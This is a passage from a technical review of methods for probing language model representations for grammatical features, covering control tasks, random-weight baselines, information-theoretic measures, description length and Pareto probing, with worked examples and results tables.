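When Hewitt and Liang wrote, the usual way to keep probes simple was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. In tagging, dropout lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for probes with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for probes with two. It helped the bilinear probe and, at a higher dropout rate, the two-layer probe on edges. Stopping training early made little difference for tags but improved the selectivity of the hidden-layer probes on edges.

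Shrinking the probe worked better. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. A linear classifier can be restricted in the same way by limiting the rank of its matrix to 10, so that all 45 scores depend on just ten combinations of the vector's numbers. Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for edges at the right strength. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences improved selectivity on tags but considerably lowered accuracy on edges.

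Acs and colleagues used 50 hidden units and 2,000 labelled words per task for their mBERT probes, both at the cautious end of these ranges. The probes also used dropout, but that probably mattered less.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The larger probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in *rental equipment*. But they often tagged *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun, though the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detects "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and combines them, which the linear probe is less able to do. If they are right, a powerful probe for grammatical number could predict "plural" where mBERT itself doesn't represent it.

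### Inflected words and unseen words

To carry the method over to the morphology of other languages, suppose a researcher probes for the case of Hungarian nouns and wants a control task. For brevity, take only the inessive ("in"), the elative ("out of") and the dative ("to"). The researcher draws one of the three for each word form:

| Word form | Meaning | Data | Case | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
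| *házban* | in the house | training | inessive | dative |
| *iskolában* | in the school | training | inessive | elative |
| *kertből* | out of the garden | training | elative | dative |
| *városnak* | to the city | training | dative | inessive |
| *városban* | in the city | test | inessive | elative |

If *városban* does not occur in the training data, a probe that has learned to connect *-ban* with the inessive still labels it correctly on the linguistic task. On the control task the probe can only perform at chance on this word, because each word's label was drawn at random, regardless of its suffix. If *városban* had occurred in the training data, a probe could have labelled it correctly on the control task by memorising its label.

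How well a probe can do on a control task therefore depends on how the researcher splits the data. Hewitt and Liang give the ceiling as the share of test tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. With *s* for that share and *c* for chance accuracy, this is

ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

If 80% of the test words also occur in training and guessing the most common label is right 25% of the time, the ceiling on control-task accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 85%. If no test word occurs in training, the ceiling is 25%.

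Acs and colleagues kept each target word form within one part of the data, so memorising training words does not help a probe label the test words. A control task is meant to detect gains from such memorisation, but the split already prevents them. The probe's accuracy on a control task should therefore be near the 41.0% that the most common label scores, no matter how large the probe is. Subtracting that from mBERT's 90.4% would give a high selectivity of 49.4 points, but this would not measure how much the probe can memorise.

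In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), the part-of-speech probes are trained and tested on the same word types, so a control probe can score high by memorising. The probes that predict the frequency of a word sequence are trained and tested on different sequences, so memorising does not help the control probe.

Selectivity is also hard to compare across languages. A Finnish or Hungarian noun has many more forms than an English one, so in an ordinary split by sentence, a smaller share of its forms appears in the training data. This lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task and raises selectivity, even if the probe and the quality of the vectors are the same.

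### What a split by word form leaves open

Even when the training and test sets share no word forms, they can share subwords. mBERT might split *házban* into *ház* and *-ban*, and *városban* into *város* and *-ban*. The probe usually takes the vector of the last subword as input, and before the first layer the stored vector of *-ban* is the same in both words. The probe can therefore learn from *házban* that *-ban* goes with the inessive and apply this to nouns that were not in its training data. This could happen often, because most probed words consist of several subwords.

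A probe that identifies the Hungarian inessive by its ending, *-ban*, has learned something true about Hungarian, but it could have learned this from 2,000 labelled words and a list of subwords, without mBERT's training. Whether this is a problem depends on the question the probe is meant to answer. The shortcut stops working when one ending serves several cases, as the Russian *-a* does, so such words are more informative about the model. A control task that assigns random labels to final subwords instead of whole words could also measure the shortcut directly.

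Even when no word form appears in both the training and test data, a probe could memorise the gender of individual nouns. A Russian noun has the same gender in all its forms, so *kniga* and *knigu*, the nominative and accusative of "book", are both feminine. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that recognises the shared stem could recall the gender of "book" without detecting gender in general. A lemma-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all forms of a dictionary word, or lemma, in the same part of the data. UD records the lemma of every word, so such a split is easy to make, but enough examples are harder to find in small treebanks. The problem is much smaller for case, number and tense, because the lemma seldom determines their values. Acs and colleagues separated only word forms, so memorised lemmas may have contributed to the 87.2% for noun gender.

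### Models with random weights

Probing a model with random weights shows how well a probe can do from the identity of subwords. Each subword still has its own vector, but the vectors contain no learned information about any language. Acs and colleagues ran their 247 tasks on two randomized versions each of mBERT and XLM-R. One had random weights throughout, and the other kept the trained subword vectors but had random layers on top. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

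| Model | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained subword vectors, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Always the most common label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

A probe on a fully random mBERT gets two thirds of the answers right, 26 points more than always guessing the most common label. This accuracy can't come from grammar that mBERT learned, and the train/test split rules out memorised word forms, so it comes mostly from subwords that training and test words share. Acs and colleagues found that probes on random models score about the same as probes on those models' input vectors, and that their scores hardly change when neighbouring words are masked or the sentence is shuffled. These probes therefore relied on the target word's subwords and made almost no use of context.

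An accuracy of 67% or even 73% is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes these features. mBERT's 90.4% is stronger evidence, since the error rate falls from 26.5% with random layers to 9.6% with trained ones. This comparison still favours mBERT too much, because the random mBERT stays frozen. The character LSTM, which could adjust all its weights to the labelled sentences, trails mBERT by only 5.4 points, compared with 16.9 points for random layers. Acs and colleagues decided against using random models as baselines because probes on them work differently from probes on trained models.

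Hewitt and Liang had the opposite problem, a random baseline that was almost as accurate as the trained model. They probed an LSTM with random weights that took ELMo's character-based word vectors as its input. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags, against 96.6% for ELMo's second contextual layer. The control task separated the two more clearly, with a selectivity of 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's layer. Individual words were harder to identify from ELMo's vectors, so the probe's accuracy on them must have come from something else. Hewitt and Liang present this as a reason to use both kinds of baseline. Random models can also be used where control tasks do not fit, for instance with names that span several words.

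A smaller training set can also expose the difference between trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang credit Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman with showing in 2018 that untrained networks nearly match trained ones on part-of-speech tagging when the probe has all the training data, but fall clearly behind when it has little. A probe needs fewer examples to learn general rules than to memorize the tags of individual words. Acs and colleagues found that their probes on trained models beat the most common label by a wide margin with only 100 training sentences, and that accuracy kept rising up to 2,000. The result at 100 sentences is good evidence that the features are easy to extract. Because accuracy also depends on the size of the training set, studies that use different amounts of data are hard to compare.

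### Linear or nonlinear probes

Although the ELMo results favour simple probes, a linear probe may miss a feature that the model encodes in a way no weighted sum can recover. Hewitt and Liang's best scores on dependency edges came from probes with hidden layers, even after they had tuned those probes for selectivity, and they concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo. In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes on information-theoretic grounds.

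The choice of probe architecture hardly matters for the four features in mBERT. Acs and colleagues tried four alternatives to their usual probe: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer but no nonlinearity, one with 100 hidden units instead of 50, and one with two hidden layers. Averaged over all 247 tasks, each scored within 0.25 percentage points of the original. The larger probes had more capacity to learn the features themselves, and if they had done so to any great extent, they should have scored higher. The average could still hide a few tasks where a nonlinear probe is clearly better.

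Newer models show much the same. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to systems with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on UD sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They trained a linear classifier and a network with 64 hidden units to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and, separately, its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form. As a control, they also gave each word form a random label. On inflection, accuracy was mostly above 90% and selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most languages the nonlinear probes were less selective than the linear ones, which suggests that they used their extra capacity to memorise. In Turkish, however, the nonlinear probe was more selective for several groups of models, especially on lexemes, which a study restricted to European languages could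 easily have missed.

Selectivity for lexemes stayed close to zero. Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers, but another explanation seems at least as likely. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme (*walked* belongs to *walk* in every sentence), just as it determines the word's random label in the control task. The two are therefore almost the same kind of task, and the difference in accuracy between them will be small whether or not the model represents lexemes well. The same caution applies to the gender of nouns, which is also a property of the word itself.

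### Do random labels isolate the probe?

The sharpest criticism of control tasks came from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They did away with the separate classifier. Their method places a series of trained vectors, called a prefix, in front of the input to GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen, and the prefix steers it towards naming the correct label as the next token. Li and colleagues compared this with a linear probe and one with hidden layers on English part-of-speech tags, with these accuracies in percent:

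| Model | Method | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 |
| Trained GPT-2 | hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 |
| Trained GPT-2 | linear | 89.56 | 48.75 |
| Random GPT-2 | prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Random GPT-2 | hidden layers | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Random GPT-2 | linear | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two baselines give conflicting results for the prefix. On a random GPT-2, it does barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn very little by itself. On the control task with the trained model, it reaches 74.48% and looks like the least selective of the three methods. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the control task. They argue that its random labels don't exclude the contribution of the vectors, because all three methods did much worse on the task with the random model than with the trained one.

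They are right about the strong reading of control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang invite by writing that only the probe itself can learn them. Li and Subramani's results also support this. A linear probe on BERT's input layer got 58.6% on the random labels for English inflection, while the same kind of probe on the last layer got 34.2%, so the difference came from the vectors.

Despite this criticism, control accuracy can still be read more weakly, as a measure of how easily one kind of probe can memorise labels from one set of vectors. Li and colleagues chose the random tags themselves, so GPT-2 cannot have encoded them. Its vectors supply the identity of the word, and the link from word to tag has to come from the prefix or the probe. Hewitt and Liang also describe the task this way at one point, saying that the probe must work out which word a vector belongs to and then produce its label.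 Control accuracy is therefore the right measure for judging a score on those same vectors, but it is less suitable for ranking models. XLM-R splits words into fewer pieces than mBERT does, which could make its words easier to identify, so a lower selectivity for XLM-R might have nothing to do with grammar.

The random GPT-2 is not a neutral baseline either. A prefix can act only through the model's layers, so it has little to work with when those layers are random, whereas a separate classifier reads the vectors directly. Li and colleagues consider this explanation themselves, and concede that the prefix could learn part of the task alone because it has trained parameters. Its failure on a random model is therefore poor evidence that it learns little on a trained one, where its score of 74.48% on arbitrary labels suggests considerable capacity to memorise.

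### Control tasks in studies of multilingual and newer models

Researchers still usually apply control tasks to part-of-speech tags, because every word has a tag and the same words recur across the data. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) studied XLM-R and its English counterpart, RoBERTa, in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. They checked their one-hidden-layer probe with random labels for 17 word classes. It scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33 percentage points. They trained on the control for only as many steps as the real task had taken. Arbitrary labels may take longer to learn, so 63% might understate what the probe could memorise.

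Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, applied control tasks to Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. They gave every word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag and tested seven masked language models, including XLM-R and versions of it with further training on African languages. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language but Igbo. They point out that the models' training data contains little text from Igbo's language family and that earlier taggers also did worst on Igbo. This explanation is sensible, but selectivity can also drop because words are easy to identify, and one would need to check the control accuracies separately to tell which was the cause. For named entities, which can consist of several words, they compared the models with randomly initialised copies, and for news topics they used an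 untrained LSTM as the baseline.

Not everyone assigns the random labels in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing, but it describes the control as random labels for inputs, without mentioning word types. If every occurrence of a word gets a fresh random label, the probe can't memorise anything that would help on new data, so even a huge probe will score at chance on it.

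*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control of roughly this sort for small models trained on artificial problems, such as deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. The control shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, and is repeated ten times. On the bit strings, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, and the real probes were right almost every time. This is a good check that the set-up doesn't leak information about the answers, but it doesn't measure a probe's capacity to memorise words, which is what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that probes on BERT and a version of Llama did far worse on random labels than on five real tasks. This result, too, is informative about memorising only if each word always gets the same random label.

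Wang and colleagues have extended the idea beyond accuracy. They trained linear probes on 19 snapshots from the training of two English models and used selectivity to measure what the vectors encoded at each stage. They also measured how strongly the model's training was acting on the directions that a probe uses. For a probe that uses *k* directions in vectors of length *d*, they took the share π of the squared gradient of the model's prediction error that falls within those directions and computed log₂(π ÷ (k/d)), which is zero if the share is what random directions would capture on average. They then subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels.

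This measure first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity on 11 of 12 tasks in the smaller model and on 9 of 12 in the larger. For the part-of-speech probes, results varied about eight times as much between random seeds when the labels were random as when they were real. Wang and colleagues averaged over three seeds for this reason. Control accuracies may well be similarly unstable, so selectivity figures based on a single random labelling, which many papers report, warrant some caution.

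## Information-theoretic measures of what a probe finds

Control tasks favour probes that memorise badly, which in practice are usually small. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) instead argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, because they define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

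### Mutual information and a probe's loss

Let T be the label of a word, such as its case, and R the word's vector. The entropy of the label is

H(T) = −Σ_t p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of label *t*. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Six equally common cases have an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, and the figure falls if some cases are more common than others. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

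I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the labels given a vector, so nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. A probe offers a substitute, because it assigns a probability q(t | r) to each label. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) for the correct labels of the test words. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of one half, that word costs 1 bit, and at 90% it costs 0.15 bits. The cross-entropy has two parts:

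H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy H(T) at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on mBERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag, ignoring error from the finite test set. Every probe gives a lower bound, and the best probe gives the tightest one. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.01 bits.

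Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the vectors encode grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, arguing that a low cross-entropy can come either from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence, which they equate with a probe that has learned the task. But the cross-entropy is the sum of H(T | R) and the KL divergence, neither of which can be negative, so it is low only when both are low. A probe can't predict labels well on new words unless the vectors contain the information, but its score doesn't show how hard that information was to extract.

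### The data-processing argument

According to the data-processing inequality, no function of a variable can carry more information about T than the variable itself. mBERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If mBERT never produces the same vector for words in two different sentences, the sentence is also a function of the vector, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) and the two quantities are equal.

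The same holds for any model that gives different sentences different vectors, including an mBERT with random weights. With a perfect probe, all such models would score the same. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we could use perfect probes to learn about language, such as how far a sentence determines a word's tag, but not about the vectors.

The argument assumes that every vector is unique. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. That makes collisions unlikely but doesn't rule them out, and it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version for models that read only from left to right. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, two different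 texts have different final vectors with probability one after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of several models and found no collisions. Their theorem does not cover mBERT, which reads in both directions, but it would be surprising if mBERT were very different.

So the assumption is probably sound, and mBERT's vectors probably contain everything that the sentence reveals about case or gender. This means the features are recoverable in principle, and no probe is needed to show it. But the conclusion is very weak, because an encrypted sentence also contains the same information as the original, and no linguist would say that encryption encodes case. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered GPT-2's exact input from its vectors for all 100 texts they tried, but their algorithm runs the model on one candidate word after another until the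 vectors match. A small classifier trained on 2,000 examples cannot do this.

### What mBERT adds to the word itself

To put mutual information in context, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control task changes the labels, whereas a control function changes the vectors. Theirs maps a word's vector back to the word type and replaces it with a static vector, which the paper calls a type-level embedding. For the embedding they used either fastText or a one-hot embedding, which starts as a random vector for each word type and is adjusted only on the labelled data. The gain is the information that the replacement destroys:

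G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They estimated the gain by subtracting the cross-entropies of two separately trained probes. For each estimate they trained 50 networks with random settings and kept the one that did best on held-out data. The table gives their results, in bits, for mBERT against fastText on part-of-speech tags and dependency labels (which name the relation between a word and its head). The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

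| Language | Training words (tags) | Tags: mBERT | Tags: fastText | Gain | Relations: mBERT | Relations: fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
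| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

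mBERT beat fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the label entropy. On dependency labels it beat fastText in all eleven, by 1.2% (Turkish) to 12.2% (English). Its advantage over one-hot embeddings on tags ranged from 7% to 31%, so the gap between mBERT and fastText is narrow largely because fastText is also pretrained.

Part-of-speech tags leave little room for a gain because most words have only one tag. In the Finnish treebank, knowing the word type reduces the uncertainty about the tag from 3.17 bits to an average of 0.06.

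The negative gains must be estimation errors, because the data-processing inequality rules them out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of fitting these functions with limited data. The cross-entropies therefore measured how well a probe can learn from mBERT's vectors with one treebank of examples, which is closer to ease of extraction than to mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues also averaged each word's subword vectors, which may blur the endings in languages such as Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

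Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control functions and control tasks are nearly equivalent as ways of choosing a probe. They tried over 10,000 probe settings on mBERT's vectors for English, French and Spanish tags, ranked them by selectivity and by gain, and reported that the two rankings "highly agree". The Spearman correlations were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings. They defend these figures by noting that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate no better with each other. That seems a better reason to distrust all the rankings than to treat the two criteria as interchangeable.

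### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that mBERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and that this may be what researchers using simple probes had in mind. They leave others to define "easier". The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of ease, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

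Yilun Xu and colleagues had just proposed one definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They restrict the observer to a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family V can reach. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, a vector that encodes case nonlinearly can have high mutual information with case but almost no usable information about it. Processing can therefore increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. The definition still assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the family, however many examples this takes. The researcher also has to choose the family.

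### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure the effort needed to extract labels from word vectors by treating the probe as a way of compressing the labels. Alice has a list of word vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a model, they can use a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. For 2,000 words with six possible case labels, that is 2,000 × 2.585, or about 5,170 bits.

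A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, because a label then costs only −log₂ p(y | x) bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message also has to cover the cost of the probe. The online code does this indirectly. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends the first *t₁* labels by the uniform code. Both of them train the probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all *n* labels. The total length is

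L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_θi(y_{t_i+1 : t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1 : t_{i+1}})

where θ_i are the probe's weights after training on the first *t_i* words, and *t_S* = *n*. The compression ratio is the length of the uniform code divided by L. Here is an invented example with two sets of vectors, A and B, for the same 2,000 words:

| Words sent | Words trained on | A: bits per word | A: total bits | B: bits per word | B: total bits |
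|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 0 | 2.585 | 323 | 2.585 | 323 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 1.6 | 200 | 2.4 | 300 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 1.0 | 250 | 2.0 | 500 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.6 | 300 | 1.2 | 600 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 0.4 | 400 |
| All | | | 1,473 | | 2,123 |

The compression ratio is 5,170 ÷ 1,473, or 3.5, for A and 2.4 for B. After 1,000 words the probes predict equally well, and their accuracies would probably be about the same. A still has the shorter code length, because the probe learned faster from A's vectors.

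Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the weights explicitly. This takes KL(β ‖ α) bits, where α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance and β is the distribution learned in training. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions takes few bits to send, so the number of bits reflects how complicated the probe needs to be. Their version also prunes units that the probe doesn't need.

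Voita and Titov (2020) tested the variational and online codes on ELMo, in English. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on the random tags of a control task, but the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order at eight of the ten probe sizes tested, and code length ranked them correctly at all ten. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

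Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. These are their results for the first contextual layer:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Online code, trained (kilobits) | Online code, random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
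| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |

On part-of-speech tags, the trained model is 2.1 points more accurate than the random model, whose code is 53% longer. The error rate also nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, so some of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Code length can also mislead. On coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter for the random model, even though the trained model was more accurate. The control-task result is a stronger argument for using code length, because accuracy led to the wrong conclusion there.

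Code lengths also depend on the amount of data. If the probe in the example encoded another 2,000 words from A at 0.3 bits each, the compression ratio would rise from 3.5 to 5.0, with the same vectors and kind of probe. Ratios from treebanks of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) make this criticism of both mutual information and description length in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They propose fixing a target loss instead and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it.

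The online code is still used, including outside language research. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to Chronos, a time series forecasting model, and uses random labels to check that the probe cannot compress noise.

### Pareto probing

When a code includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, its length depends on the prior distribution α, and a researcher can pick a prior that favours the probes they prefer. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Pareto Probing* and prefer to report accuracy and complexity side by side. They train many probes on the same vectors and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, measures how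 good the trade-off is.

The paper defines a probe's complexity in several ways. For linear probes, it uses the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which measures the matrix's overall size). For probes with hidden layers, it shuffles the labels of the training words and measures how many of the shuffled labels the probe can memorise. Unlike in a control task, the same word can get a different label each time it appears.

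Judging probes by simplicity alone would favor one-hot embeddings, because the simplest probes can use little beyond a word's identity. Weighing accuracy against complexity didn't help mBERT much on part-of-speech tagging. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot embeddings gave higher accuracy than mBERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A dictionary that assigns each word its most frequent training tag was right between 72% and 87% of the time. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to show the benefits of contextual vectors.

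They proposed full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to find each word's head and gets no context except what the vectors contain. The table has the hypervolumes with memorised labels as the measure of complexity:

| Task | Vectors | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | mBERT | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Part-of-speech tags | fastText | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
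| Dependency labels | mBERT | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Dependency labels | fastText | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Dependency parsing | mBERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Dependency parsing | fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The gap is widest for parsing, except in Marathi, which has very little training data. The comparison is good evidence that mBERT makes syntax easier to extract than static vectors do, but weaker evidence that simple tasks are useless for comparing models. Two models whose probes score the same when trained on a whole treebank might well score differently when the probes are trained on fifty labelled words.

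### Learners with limited data

This was the reply that Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, gave to the call for harder tasks. They replace the all-knowing observer of the 2020 argument with a learner who has seen a data set d_N of N labelled words:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The measure is the difference between two cross-entropies, one for a learner who predicts from label frequencies alone and one for a learner who also sees the vectors. With no training data, the difference is zero. As the amount of data grows, it approaches the mutual information if the learner's family of models contains the true distribution, and otherwise the usable information for that family. Unlike mutual information, the measure does not obey the data-processing inequality, so mBERT's vectors can be more informative to the learner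 than the sentence itself. The measure can be negative if the vectors make the learner's predictions worse.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on amounts of data ranging from one word to a whole treebank. For part-of-speech tags, mBERT and fastText were about equally informative in Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For English dependency labels, probes given contextual vectors did worse than probes given no vectors when examples were scarce, because they overfitted the vectors' many dimensions. A fully Bayesian learner would average over all plausible weights, but the experiments used only the single most probable set, so the learning curves are those of ordinary regularised probes.

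Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score vectors by the Bayesian evidence, the probability of all the labels averaged over the weights that a prior allows:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ) dθ

Very flexible probes spread their probability over many possible labellings, so the evidence penalises needless complexity. For a Bayesian learner, −log₂ of the evidence equals the length of an online code that sends one label at a time, so this measure is closely related to description length. The main difference is that Immer and colleagues compared sets of vectors using the probe that suited each set best, which was seldom linear.

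Immer and colleagues compared mBERT with fastText in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. fastText was better for tense. mBERT was better for dependency labels in every language, and for case in every language except Turkish. They attribute the Turkish result to the language's long chains of regular endings, which suit fastText's use of character sequences. These findings fit the accuracies reported by Acs and colleagues, in which mBERT's lead over fastText was large for noun case and tiny for verb tense.

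Description length, Pareto curves and the Bayesian measures all describe how easily an outside classifier can learn a feature. mBERT's own layers may extract that feature more or less easily. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that a probe should have exactly the same form as the model component that reads the vectors. Their probe, built like a single attention head, could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa. This makes it plausible that the models' attention heads have access to syntax, but the paper leaves open whether they use it.

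## Which layers the features can be read from

mBERT produces 13 sets of vectors. In the lowest, the embedding layer (layer 0), a word's vectors contain no information about the rest of the sentence, while the highest set is used to predict masked words. Comparing the layers should show at which layer a feature such as case becomes readable and whether it stays readable to the top, but the answer depends a good deal on how the researcher compares them.

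### Separate probes and learned weights

The simplest method is to train one probe per layer and compare their accuracies. The alternative is to train a single probe on a blend of all the layers, as Acs and colleagues did in their main experiments, and then look at the weights w_0 to w_12 that it learned. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, summarised such weights by their centre of gravity:

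centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ × w_ℓ

The center of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's mixing weight. Tenney and colleagues took a high value to mean that the upper layers hold the relevant information.

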